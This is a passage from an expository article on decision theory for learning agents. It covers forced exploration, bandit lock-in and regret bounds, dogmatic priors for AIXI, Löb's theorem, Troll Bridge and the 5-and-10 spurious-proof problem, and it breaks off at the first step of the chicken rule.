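# Forced exploration and self-referential failures in decision theory for learning agents

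## What the problem is, and the ideas needed to follow it

Decision theory for learning agents studies how a person or machine that improves with experience should choose what to do. To compare two actions, the agent needs a belief about how each would turn out, including the one it is about to reject, but experience tests only its beliefs about the actions it takes. Someone who wrongly thinks a restaurant is bad eats elsewhere and never finds out. The usual remedy is forced exploration, in which a fixed rule makes the learner try every action now and then, whatever it expects to gain. This works well in many ordinary problems, but it fails in strange ways when the learner can reason about its own decision procedure, or when something in its surroundings can predict what it will do. Those failures are hard to explain without some vocabulary from machine learning, a long-running dispute in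 philosophy and one theorem of mathematical logic.

### Agents, policies and exploration

In this field, an agent is anything that chooses actions and gets results back. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the standard arrangement using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. The agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. The reward is a number, and the agent tries to maximize the total. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does after every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. An agent's "beliefs" can simply be the probabilities and estimates it uses to apply its policy.

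A commuter has two ways to work. The main road always takes 30 minutes. She has driven the back road once, and it took 40. She thinks there is a one in ten chance that she hit a bad day and the back road normally takes 20 minutes, and a nine in ten chance that 40 is normal. Her estimate for the back road is therefore 38 minutes, so if she follows the policy "take the road with the lower estimate", she takes the main road every morning. If the back road normally takes 20 minutes, she loses ten minutes a day and never finds out, because she learns nothing about the back road by driving the main road.

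Driving the back road again would be exploration, which means taking an action to learn what it does even though another action currently looks better. Suppose one more trip would show her whether the road is faster, but would take 8 minutes longer on average. If she has 100 further trips ahead of her, a one-in-ten chance of saving 10 minutes on each gives an expected saving of 100 minutes, so she should try it. With only 5 trips left, the expected saving is 5 minutes, so she should not. This expected gain in later reward is called the value of information, and an agent that plans far enough ahead will sometimes explore to obtain it without any special rule. But the calculation relies on the same belief that the trip would test. If she had put the chance of a 20-minute road at one in a thousand, the expected saving over 100 trips would be one minute and the expected delay from trying the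 road almost ten, so she would never try it. Forced exploration makes an agent explore regardless of its estimates. In its most common form, ε-exploration, the agent takes each action with some small probability ε (epsilon), say one morning in fifty.

The commuter can do all of this without thinking about herself. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like AIXI "dualistic" because they stand outside their environment, as a player sits outside a video game, and only have to work out which game they are playing. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so its own choice is a fact about that world that it and other agents may be able to predict.

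### What an action indicates and what it causes

An agent's conditional expectation for an action is the payoff it expects on learning that it takes that action. Its counterfactual expectation is the payoff it thinks taking the action would cause. Usually the two are equal, but they can differ because one event may be evidence for another without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Heads on the first toss is evidence that the second will land heads, but doesn't cause it to.

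Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the action with the highest conditional expectation, and causal decision theory (CDT) the one with the highest counterfactual expectation. Both expectations are calculated by multiplying the payoff of doing an action A in each possible state of the world S by a probability, then adding up the results. Only the probability differs. For EDT it is P(S | A), the probability of S given A. For CDT, in the version that Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1972 and Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978, it is the probability that S would hold if the agent did A.

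Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, presented the case in which the two rules recommend different choices, and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has put two boxes in front of the agent. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the being predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. The being has already made its prediction, and the agent may now take the opaque box alone or both boxes.

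Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. Conditional on taking one box, the agent expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Conditional on taking both, it expects 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. So EDT recommends taking one box. CDT recommends taking both, because the choice cannot change a prediction that has already been made. If p is the probability that the million is there, the agent expects p × $1,000,000 from one box and p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 from both, so taking both is better for every value of p. With these payoffs, EDT favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 percent, so the two theories conflict even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance.

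Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* reduces the dispute to two arguments. The argument for taking one box is that people who do so tend to walk away rich. The argument for taking both is that the opaque box is already full or empty, so leaving $1,000 behind gains nothing. Defenders of CDT accept that one-boxers tend to end up richer, but reply that the problem rewards irrationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can also accept that someone who saw the problem coming would do well to cultivate a disposition to take one box, while insisting that taking both is still the rational act once the boxes are there. This concession is larger than it may look, because a disposition is close to what a learning theorist calls a policy.

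Logical decision theory is a family of theories that treat a choice as the output of a computation that one can reason about logically. The Alignment Forum's page on *Newcomb's Problem* gives its principle as "Decide as though you are choosing the logical output of your decision algorithm." In Newcomb's Problem, the prediction depends on that same output, so such an agent takes one box. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, motivate this approach with two identical deterministic programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If p is the probability that the other program cooperates, CDT computes 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, so it defects. But the other program runs the same code and defects too, so each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated.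 Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that many decision theorists accept this outcome as rational, but they object that CDT holds one program's action fixed while varying the other's, which is logically impossible here even though neither program causally affects the other.

A learner can estimate conditional expectations from a record of its past choices by averaging the payoffs from the rounds in which it took a given action. Counterfactual expectations also require an assumption about what the action leaves unchanged. In a later post, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski argues that the two should be equal, because he can construct bets that guarantee a loss to any agent for which they differ. He also concedes there that EDT agents do silly things in the Troll Bridge problem.

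### Actions of probability zero

Conditional expectation is undefined for an action that the agent is certain it will not take. Probability theory defines P(S | A) as P(S and A) divided by P(A). For such an action A, both probabilities are 0, so the fraction is 0/0. An agent that can take either a $10 bill or a $5 bill, and is sure that it will take the $10, therefore has no conditional expectation for taking the $5.

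A deterministic program could easily be certain of what it will do, though people seldom are. A Bayesian probability distribution gives probability 1 to every logical truth, including what a deterministic program outputs on a given input. A Bayesian agent that knows its own code should therefore know its action before it acts. Causal decision theory (CDT) avoids dividing by the action's probability, but it still runs into difficulty. A common version represents the world as a causal graph, cuts the arrows that lead into the agent's action, and sets the action by hand. Soares and Fallenstein object that an accurate description of a machine contains transistors, but no single node that is "the action".

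If the agent is slightly uncertain about which action it will take, the fraction is well defined but can still be misleading. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of its actions and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. If this agent learned that it was taking the best action, it would conclude that something had damaged it and would pay a significant sum for a reset. The best action therefore looks bad to the agent for reasons unrelated to the action's effects.

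Forced exploration therefore has a second use, besides helping the commuter. It keeps the probability of every action above zero and bases the agent's estimate for each action on real trials. Demski and Garrabrant add the condition that the agent must be unable to tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat exploratory rounds as a separate case and apply nothing it learned from them to other rounds.

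### Provability and Löb's theorem

Many papers on agents that know their own code model them as theorem provers, which makes precise what such an agent can know about itself. These agents prove theorems in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. PA has a few axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, and a principle of induction.

PA is a theory of numbers, but Kurt Gödel found a way to express claims about proofs in it by assigning a code number to every formula and every proof. "Number p codes a correct proof of the formula with number x" is then a relation between two numbers, and "some number codes a proof of S" is a sentence of arithmetic. □S is shorthand for that sentence and means "S is provable in PA". If ⊥ stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then □⊥ is the claim that PA proves a contradiction, and its negation is the claim that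 PA is consistent.

Everything PA proves is true of the natural numbers, but PA cannot in general prove, even for a single sentence S, that if PA proves S then S holds, or □S → S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts that Leon Henkin asked in 1952 what follows about a sentence that asserts its own provability, and that Martin Löb answered him three years later with a more general result. Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □S → S, then PA proves S. PA therefore cannot prove □S → S when it does not prove S.

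The discussion of Patrick LaVictoire's *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* applies the theorem to a false sentence S, "2 + 2 = 5". If PA proved that S has no proof in PA, it would trivially prove that if S has a proof, then S is true, which is □S → S. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove S. So if PA is consistent, it cannot even prove that S has no proof. The same argument with ⊥ in place of S gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

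The proof uses a sentence B that PA proves equivalent to "□B → S". In effect, B is the claim "if PA proves this sentence, then S". Gödel's diagonalization lemma guarantees that such a sentence exists. Now assume that PA proves □S → S.

1. If PA proves B, it also proves the equivalent sentence □B → S. Whatever PA proves, it can also prove to be provable, so it proves □B too, and from the pair it proves S. All of this reasoning can take place inside PA, so PA proves □B → □S.
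2. Join this to the assumption □S → S, and PA proves □B → S.
3. But □B → S is equivalent to B, so PA proves B.
4. Since PA proves B, it proves □B, and with step 2 it proves S.

The steps don't depend on what S is about. The only assumption they need about S is that a proof of S would make S true.

### Programs that reason about their own code

A program can refer to itself much as B does, using a trick called quining. The program has two parts, instructions and a quoted copy of those instructions stored as data. The copy leaves out the rest of the program because a quotation of the complete text would have to contain itself. When the program runs, the instructions write out the stored copy twice, once bare and once in quotation marks, and the result is the text of the whole program. The program can then treat its own text like any other text, for instance by searching for proofs about what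 a program with that text will output. Fenner (2007), in *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users*, shows the connection between self-reference in logic and in programs by deriving Gödel's theorems and Löb's from a few facts about computer programs.

A toy case shows how Löb's theorem affects such a program. The program searches through all the proofs of PA in turn, and if it finds a proof that it turns left, it turns left. Let S be "the program turns left". The code ensures that a proof of S would make S true, and PA can prove this, so PA proves □S → S. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves S. The search therefore succeeds and the program turns left, though nothing in its surroundings makes left the better choice. The same program with "right" in place of "left" would turn right. This is why MIRI's papers often cite Löb's theorem, which dates from 1955. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains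 that the theorem illustrates the basic self-reference that arises when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe.

### Troll Bridge and the two literatures behind it

The best-known puzzle in this area is Troll Bridge. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and its only other route, through the stream, is safe but worse. A troll will blow up the bridge with the agent on it if and only if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. The agent becomes certain, through a proof that uses Löb's theorem, that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, so it takes the stream. Demski's post *Troll Bridge* credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

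The problem draws on learning theory and logical decision theory, where researchers had different reasons for making agents take actions they would otherwise avoid. Learning theorists, who have studied repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs ("bandit" problems) since the 1950s, wanted data on every option. Logical decision theorists wanted to stop an agent from rejecting an action merely because it could prove it would not take that action. The two lines of work met when researchers began studying agents that both learn from experience and reason about themselves, including agents that use logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical sentences.

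In *Troll Bridge*, Demski contrasts agents that reason logically about themselves with an ordinary reinforcement learner, which explores at random and does no logical reasoning. If the troll blows up the bridge on every exploratory crossing, this learner may never learn to cross, because every crossing it tries ends badly. But if its initial estimate of the value of crossing is high enough, it crosses by choice, gets a good result, and keeps crossing. A high initial estimate doesn't help an agent that reasons logically about itself, because its argument against crossing doesn't depend on that estimate.

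## How a learner gets stuck on a bad choice, and the rules that force it to explore (1952–2015)

Statisticians and economists knew long before Troll Bridge that a learner can settle on a bad action even when its arithmetic is correct. For example, a learner might choose each round between two slot machines. It knows that the old machine always pays 0.5. It thinks the new machine is equally likely to always pay 0.7 or always pay 0.2, and a single pull would reveal which.

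On average the new machine pays ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.45, less than the old machine's 0.5. A greedy learner, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, therefore pulls the old machine every round, just as the commuter always takes the main road. If the new machine actually pays 0.7, the learner loses 0.2 a round forever. Settling permanently on an inferior action is called lock-in.

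Overestimates don't last in the same way. A learner that wrongly expected 0.6 from the new machine would pull it, receive 0.2 and go back. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, studies this asymmetry, called the "hot stove effect". He proves that the bias towards low estimates remains even if the learner keeps sampling a bad-looking option, but less often.

### What one pull is worth

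The commuter had a fixed number of trips ahead of her. A learner with no fixed end in sight can instead use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that a reward one round away counts γ times as much as a reward now, a reward two rounds away γ² times as much, and so on. Pulling the new machine costs 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 on average. Half the time the pull reveals a machine that pays 0.7, and the learner gains 0.2 in every later round. Otherwise it returns to the old machine and loses nothing more. The expected gain is 0.1 per later round, and its discounted total is

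0.1 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.1 × γ/(1 − γ).

This value of information exceeds the loss of 0.05 when γ/(1 − γ) > ½, that is, when γ > 1/3.

If γ is below 1/3, even a Bayesian learner that does this calculation perfectly never pulls the new machine. Its beliefs stay the same from round to round, so it gets the same answer each time and never learns how good the machine is.

Pessimism has the same effect as impatience, as it did for the commuter. If p is the probability that the new machine pays 0.7, one pull loses an expected 0.3 − 0.5p and gains an expected 0.2p in each later round. The learner will try the machine only if γ is above about 0.926 when p is 0.1, or above about 0.993 when p is 0.01. For any γ below 1, the learner will never try the machine if p is low enough.

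### Robbins and the forced trial

According to the National Academy of Sciences (2024), Herbert Robbins was still relatively new to statistics when he put the general problem to his colleagues in the early 1950s. In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, Robbins (1952) considers an experimenter who can take a total of n observations from two sources of random results, such as coins, seed varieties or medical treatments, and wants the largest possible expected sum of those observations. For example, if the experimenter has two coins of unknown bias and earns a dollar for every head, they must decide which coin to toss next.

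Robbins first tried keeping the same coin after heads and switching after tails. Over many tosses, this rule loses at most about 17.2 cents per toss compared with always tossing the better coin. Picking a coin at random and staying with it can lose 50 cents. But the switching rule keeps returning to the worse coin, however much evidence there is against that coin, so its loss per toss does not shrink to zero.

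His better rule fixes two lists of rounds in advance. The experimenter must toss coin A on rounds in the first list and coin B on rounds in the second. On all other rounds, the experimenter tosses whichever coin has the higher average so far. Both lists go on forever, but they thin out, so their share of all rounds falls towards zero. For example, the rule could force A on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16, ... and B on rounds 2, 5, 10, 17, .... By round 10,000 it has forced 199 tosses, just under 2 percent of the total.

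Robbins proved that the average payoff under this rule converges, with probability 1, to that of the better coin. The forced trials never end, so by the law of large numbers both coins' observed averages converge to their true means, however misleading the early results were. The trials also become rare enough that their effect on the average payoff shrinks to zero. The proof works for any two sources whose results have well-defined means, and it does not use the experimenter's prior beliefs.

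With the two slot machines, the same schedule makes the learner pull the new machine in the first round. If that machine pays 0.7, lock-in never begins. If it pays 0.2, the learner makes 100 forced pulls in 10,000 rounds and loses 30 in total, an average of 0.003 a round.

### Optimal learners that stop too early

Robbins judged a rule by its average payoff over an unlimited number of rounds, and a finite loss doesn't affect that average. Economists usually assume that people discount the future, and then the best plan can include giving up on learning which option is best. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) applied this idea to a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. Each possible price is like a slot machine, and the seller learns about a price only by charging it. Rothschild showed that a seller who experiments optimally can still, with positive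 probability, settle on the wrong price forever.

To see why, suppose the new machine now pays either 1 or 0 in each round, with a 70 percent chance of a win if it is good and a 20 percent chance if it is bad. The average payoffs are the same as before, but one pull no longer reveals whether the machine is good. A fairly patient learner, with γ = 0.9, begins by trying the new machine. If the first two pulls both lose, Bayes' rule lowers its probability that the machine is good from 50 percent to about 12 percent. Even a pull that revealed for certain whether the machine is good would be worth making only if that probability were above about 13 percent. An ordinary pull reveals less, so the learner goes back to the old machine and never tries the new one again. A good machine loses its first two rounds 9 percent of the time, so when the new machine is better, this learner permanently abandons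 it at least 9 percent of the time, despite planning perfectly.

Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, proved a broader version of this result. Under general conditions, the beliefs of an optimal learner who discounts future rewards eventually settle, but not necessarily on the truth. Whether the best plan includes full learning depends on the problem. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* adds customers who act strategically towards the seller, and finds that the seller's best prices then often reveal nothing useful.

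These results don't settle whether lock-in is a fault. Rothschild's seller has no reason to regret the plan, since the seller expected each further experiment to cost more than it was worth. Anyone who wants the learner to find the best action eventually, whatever its initial beliefs, needs a rule that overrides those beliefs.

### The least exploration that will do

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, worked out how much exploration such a rule needs. They measured a rule by its regret, the expected total it loses over n rounds by not always choosing the best option. A rule that always pulls the same machine has no regret if that machine happens to be best, so they considered only rules whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of n, whatever the true payoffs are.

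Under mild conditions on the payoffs, any such rule must try each inferior option at least about (ln n)/I times in n rounds, where ln is the natural logarithm. The number I, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how quickly results from the inferior option reveal that they don't come from one as good as the best. For two machines that pay 1 or 0, with a chance a of winning on the worse machine and b on the better,

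I = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

If the chances are 0.2 and 0.5, I is about 0.193, and the formula gives about 36 pulls of the worse machine in the first thousand rounds and 72 in the first million. If they are 0.4 and 0.5, I is only about 0.020, and the figures rise to roughly 340 and 690. The formula is exact only in the limit, but it gives a fair idea of the scale. The number of pulls keeps growing with the number of rounds, so the learner can never stop exploring, though it can explore very rarely.

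The proof compares the real situation with an imaginary one in which the worse machine is slightly better than its rival. After m pulls of that machine, the results are typically about e^(mI) times more likely in the real situation than in the imaginary one. If m is well below (ln n)/I, this factor is smaller than n. Results that make the learner drop the machine would then also occur too often in the imaginary situation, where dropping it reduces the total reward by an amount proportional to n. The rule would do badly there, which contradicts the requirement that it do well in every case.

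Forced exploration has to continue forever only because results are noisy. When each machine always pays the same amount, as in the first example, a single pull is enough to tell with certainty whether a machine pays 0.7 or 0.2, so the bound doesn't apply.

Lai and Robbins also pointed out that the best times for the forced trials in Robbins's schedule depend on the unknown payoffs, so nobody can choose them in advance. They proposed letting the data determine the schedule.

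### Random exploration that fades

ε-exploration replaces Robbins's fixed schedule with chance. With ε = 0.1, the learner picks one of the two machines at random in a tenth of all rounds. That forces a pull of the new machine once in 20 rounds on average, so the learner soon finds out whether the machine pays 0.7. But it never stops. If the new machine pays 0.2, the learner goes on losing 0.3 in one round out of 20, which comes to 1,500 over 100,000 rounds.

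The natural correction is to let ε shrink, but not too fast. If ε is 1/t in round t, the expected number of forced pulls of the new machine is half of 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, a sum that grows without limit, and the learner is certain to try the new machine eventually. If ε is 1/t², the corresponding sum is finite, and the learner has about a 36 percent chance of never trying the new machine.

Reinforcement learning, where actions also change the situation that the learner faces next, needs the same balance. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. Kearns and Singh note that these estimates are sure to converge on the true values if the learner visits every situation infinitely often, but that the guarantee doesn't provide a strategy for doing so. Such a strategy should meet a condition usually called "greedy in the limit with infinite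 exploration", a name from *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000). The learner must try every action infinitely often in each situation that keeps recurring, and its behaviour must converge on taking the action with the highest estimate. Robbins's schedule meets both requirements for a pair of coins, while a constant ε fails the second and 1/t² fails the first.

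Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that an ε proportional to 1/t keeps regret logarithmic, which is the best possible rate of growth, but setting the proportion correctly requires knowing a lower bound on the gap between the best machine and the next best. In their simulations of 100,000 rounds, a well-tuned version of the rule beat its rivals in almost every case, but its performance dropped quickly when the tuning was wrong. It also did worse when there were many inferior machines, because it spreads its random trials evenly over good and bad ones.

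### Optimism and index rules

A learner can also explore without random choices or a schedule if it assumes the best about whatever it hasn't tried. If it starts with an estimate of 1, the highest possible payoff, for the new machine, it pulls that machine at once and learns the actual payoff. When payoffs are noisy, though, an unlucky start can lower the average below 0.5 and leave a greedy learner stuck as before.

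Upper-confidence rules renew the learner's optimism by adding a bonus to each machine's average that reflects how uncertain the average is. The learner then pulls the machine with the highest total. Lai and Robbins used upper confidence bounds to decide when to try an apparently inferior machine again. In *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, Lai later proposed a simple class of rules based on these bounds and proved that the rules are optimal in the long run, both in average performance under a prior and for each possible set of payoffs separately. In the version that Auer and colleagues call UCB1, the bonus is √(2 ln n / m), where n is the number of rounds so far and m is the number of times the learner has pulled that machine.

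Each pull makes the bonus smaller, and each round without a pull makes it slightly larger. Suppose the new machine pays 0.2, and the learner gives a bonus only to that machine because it already knows the old one. It pulls the new machine whenever the total of payout and bonus, 0.2 + √(2 ln n / m), is more than 0.5, so m rises to about 22 × ln n, or about 150 pulls in the first thousand rounds and 310 in the first million. However bad the machine looks, its total eventually rises above 0.5 again and the learner gives it another try. If the machine pays 0.7, its total never falls below 0.7, so the learner stays with it.

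UCB1 is an index rule. It scores each option using only that option's own record and the round number, then picks the option with the highest score. The best-known index, named after John Gittins, is the fixed payoff per round that would make a discounting learner indifferent between taking that payoff forever and having the option available to try. For the new machine in the first example, the index is (0.45 − 0.1γ)/(1 − 0.5γ), which equals 0.45 at γ = 0, exactly 0.5 at γ = 1/3, and about 0.65 at γ = 0.9. The index therefore includes the value of information, and comparing it with 0.5 gives the same threshold as before, γ = 1/3.

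Always taking the option with the highest Gittins index is optimal for a learner that discounts future rewards, provided the options are independent. *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations* (Wang, 2023) weakens the independence assumption. But Rothschild showed that an optimal plan of this kind can still end in lock-in. An option's Gittins index stays the same while the learner ignores it, whereas its UCB1 score keeps rising.

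### Thompson sampling

In Thompson sampling, named after William R. Thompson, the learner picks a hypothesis at random before each choice, using its current probabilities for the hypotheses, and acts as though the one it picked were true. In the first example, it picks "the new machine pays 0.7" half the time and pulls the new machine whenever it does. The chance that it still hasn't tried the machine after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. A pessimistic learner that gives the good hypothesis a probability of one in a hundred takes longer, but is still certain to try the machine eventually.

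A greedy learner gets stuck because its belief about an untried machine doesn't change. Under Thompson sampling, that fixed belief gives the machine the same chance of being tried in every round, so the learner is certain to try it eventually. With noisy payoffs, the learner pulls each machine with roughly the probability it assigns to that machine being the best, so it explores less as evidence builds up.

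### A prior that no amount of data corrects

The learners so far had simple beliefs about a few machines. AIXI, Hutter's ideal learner, starts with some probability for every computable environment (its prior) and updates by Bayes' rule. It plans ahead to maximize expected discounted reward, taking the value of information fully into account. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that whether AIXI explores enough still depends entirely on its prior.

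They start with any computable policy π and any ordinary AIXI prior ξ. They then define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but permanently gives no reward once the agent departs from it. Finally, they mix ν and ξ in the proportions 1 to δ, where δ is a small positive number. This "dogmatic prior" still gives some probability to every computable environment, so it is a legitimate prior for AIXI.

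Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent compares actions by a discounted average of future rewards.

1. If the agent keeps to π, it expects the same reward whether ν or ξ is right. Call this V.
2. If it departs from π, it gets 0 in ν, which has probability 1/(1 + δ). In the remaining cases, which have probability δ/(1 + δ), it gets at most 1. Its expected reward is therefore less than δ.
3. So whenever V is greater than δ, following π is the only optimal choice.

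With δ = 0.01, an agent that expects an average reward of 0.02 from π will keep following π, even if another policy would earn 1 every round.

More data doesn't help, because Bayes' rule shifts probability between two hypotheses only when they assign different probabilities to what the agent observes. ν and ξ assign the same probability to every observation as long as the agent follows π, so the probability of ν stays at 1/(1 + δ) however long the agent runs. The agent could refute ν only by departing from π, which it never does while π yields enough reward. AIXI's beliefs about the value of its own policy still converge on the truth, and only its beliefs about policies it doesn't follow stay wrong.

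The two slot machines show how this differs from ordinary pessimism. In the earlier example, a patient enough learner would try the new machine however unlikely it was to be good. But if the learner also assigns a probability above one in six to the hypothesis that one pull of the new machine stops all payments forever, no discount factor below 1 makes a pull worthwhile.

Leike and Hutter extend the result to all Bayesian reinforcement learners, provided that one may reweight the prior freely. A suitable dogmatic prior can keep an agent on any machine with a nonzero expected reward. It can also make AIXI predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing. The result doesn't apply to an agent whose planning horizon grows without limit in a class of environments where it can always get back to any situation, because no such environment contains a permanent punishment.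 *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the construction to sets of environments that don't include the mixture ξ itself, by pairing each environment with a copy that differs only in giving no reward after the agent departs from π.

Leike and Hutter's prior is open to the objection that nobody would choose it. *Musings on Exploration*, a post about decision theory, argues that a law of nature that takes effect only when the agent does one particular thing needs extra bits to describe, so a prior that favours simple hypotheses should give it little weight. This is a reasonable argument against the extreme cases, but which hypotheses count as simple depends on the programming language used to write them, and Leike and Hutter's prior corresponds to a choice of language. With δ = 0.01, a program for the ordinary language needs only 7 extra bits to run in the dogmatic one.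 Leike and Hutter agree that such a language is unnatural, but report that an attempt to define a natural one failed. Laurent Orseau had already shown that AIXI does not learn to act optimally in every computable environment.

Leike and Hutter blame discounting, which makes the agent start exploiting what it has learned before it has explored enough to overcome the biases of its prior. As a remedy, they discuss adding a rule that makes the agent explore. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore designed in 2013, has such a rule, and its average performance converges to the optimum in every computable environment, whatever language defines its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling for the same purpose. Catt's *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an agent with a stronger guarantee, called Inq, whose performance itself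 converges to the optimum, not just its average performance. Leike and Hutter doubt that this kind of convergence is a good goal, because BayesExp must take exploratory actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, including some that do irreversible damage.

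## Agents that decide by proof, and the rule against proving one's own action (2010–2014)

A learner with a dogmatic prior avoids an action because of a false belief that a single trial could refute. But an agent that knows its own code can get stuck on a bad action even when everything it believes is true and proved. Researchers ran into this problem from 2010 onwards, mostly on the discussion site LessWrong, while trying to specify exactly how a program could choose its actions.

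### Choosing by proof

Suppose the agent and its world are both deterministic programs, and the agent can read the code of both. The code determines which action the agent takes, so it is unclear what it would mean to compare that action with the others. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, proposed an agent that makes the comparison by proving theorems. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of sentences of the form "if the agent takes action a, the payoff is u". When the search ends, it takes the action for which it has proved the highest payoff.

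In Newcomb's Problem, for example, the world program runs the agent's code once to determine whether to fill the opaque box, and again to determine which boxes the agent takes. Both runs give the same answer, so anyone who reads the world program can prove that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000, without knowing how the agent decides. The agent finds these proofs and takes one box.

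Slepnev credited Vladimir Nesov, Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky with the ideas behind his agent. Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), one of the logical decision theories, judges each policy by how well things would go if the agent's algorithm followed it. Slepnev's agent acts only once, before observing anything, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an action.

An agent that decides by proof also doesn't have to locate itself in the world. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) compares proof search with a version of UDT that uses a graph of the world. In the graph version, someone has to mark every place where the agent's algorithm runs, including copies written in other programming languages. Proof search doesn't need these marks, because the consequences for every copy follow from the assumption "this program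 outputs a".

The weak point of the 2010 design was its maximum proof length, which nothing in the world program determines. But an agent without a limit must eventually stop and act on the proofs it has found, and those may be silly. In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. If an agent is going to take a $10 bill, the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 bill, Santa appears" is true, and PA may well be able to prove it.

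### The 5-and-10 problem

cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that such proofs are a problem for UDT. (cousin_it is Slepnev's name on the forum.) The standard illustration is the 5-and-10 problem, in which an agent that wants only money can take either $5 or $10.

In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent searches for a proof of any sentence of the form "taking the $5 gives x, and taking the $10 gives y" in which x is greater than y. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. The world program pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent looks sensible because we wouldn't expect it to find a proof that the $5 is better.

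Let A be the agent's choice and U its payoff, and let S be the sentence "if A = 5, then U = 5, and if A = 10, then U = 0". For simplicity, let the search cover every proof in PA.

1. Suppose PA proves S. The search then finds a proof that favours the $5, so A = 5.
2. The world program pays out what the agent takes, so U = 5. The first half of S is true.
3. Since A = 5, "A = 10" is false, and a conditional with a false first part is true. The second half of S, "if A = 10, then U = 0", is therefore true as well.
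4. So if PA proves S, then S is true. Steps 1 to 3 use nothing but the code of the two programs, so PA can prove this too: it proves □S → S.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.
6. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

Everything PA has proved here is true. The agent does get $5 for taking the $5, and the claim about the $10 is true only because the agent never takes it. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. Like the commuter who never drives the back road, the agent never takes the action that would show its low estimate to be misleading. Searching longer doesn't help either, because an agent that gives up early takes the $10 by default, while one that searches for long enough takes the $5.

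Demski and Garrabrant admit that they biased the example by making the $10 the default and the $5 the response to a proof. An agent that treated the two actions more equally would accept any proof about what they pay and then take the better one. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the $10, because the ordinary proof, which gets the payoffs directly from the world program, is very short.

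That protection disappears in a more complicated world, such as one whose program does a long calculation before paying out the $10. The ordinary proof has to include the calculation, so it gets longer. As cousin_it points out, a spurious proof can leave the calculation out because it relies on the agent never taking the $10, so it stays about the same length. An agent that looks for short proofs first may then find the spurious one before the ordinary one.

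The same post describes an agent that acts on any valid proof it receives from another program, Q. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10, but Q searches only for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and every other action yields at most 5. If Q finds such a proof, the agent takes action 1, which makes the proved statement true, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. The agent checks it, finds no error and gets 5. Nesov commented that Q differs from an ordinary proof search only in ignoring the ordinary proofs, and that this is enough to make the spurious proof's conclusion true. Checking proofs for validity therefore doesn't protect an agent from a source that selects which proofs to pass on.

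Fallenstein's note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, revisited the problem for agents that take an action only after proving that it achieves a goal.

### The chicken rule

Nesov's remedy was to make the agent take any action it can prove it won't take. By his own account, he had formulated the rule explicitly by about April 2011 as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) describes an agent that uses this rule under the name "playing chicken with the universe". The agent follows three steps.

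1. If PA proves that the agent won't take some action, take that action at once.
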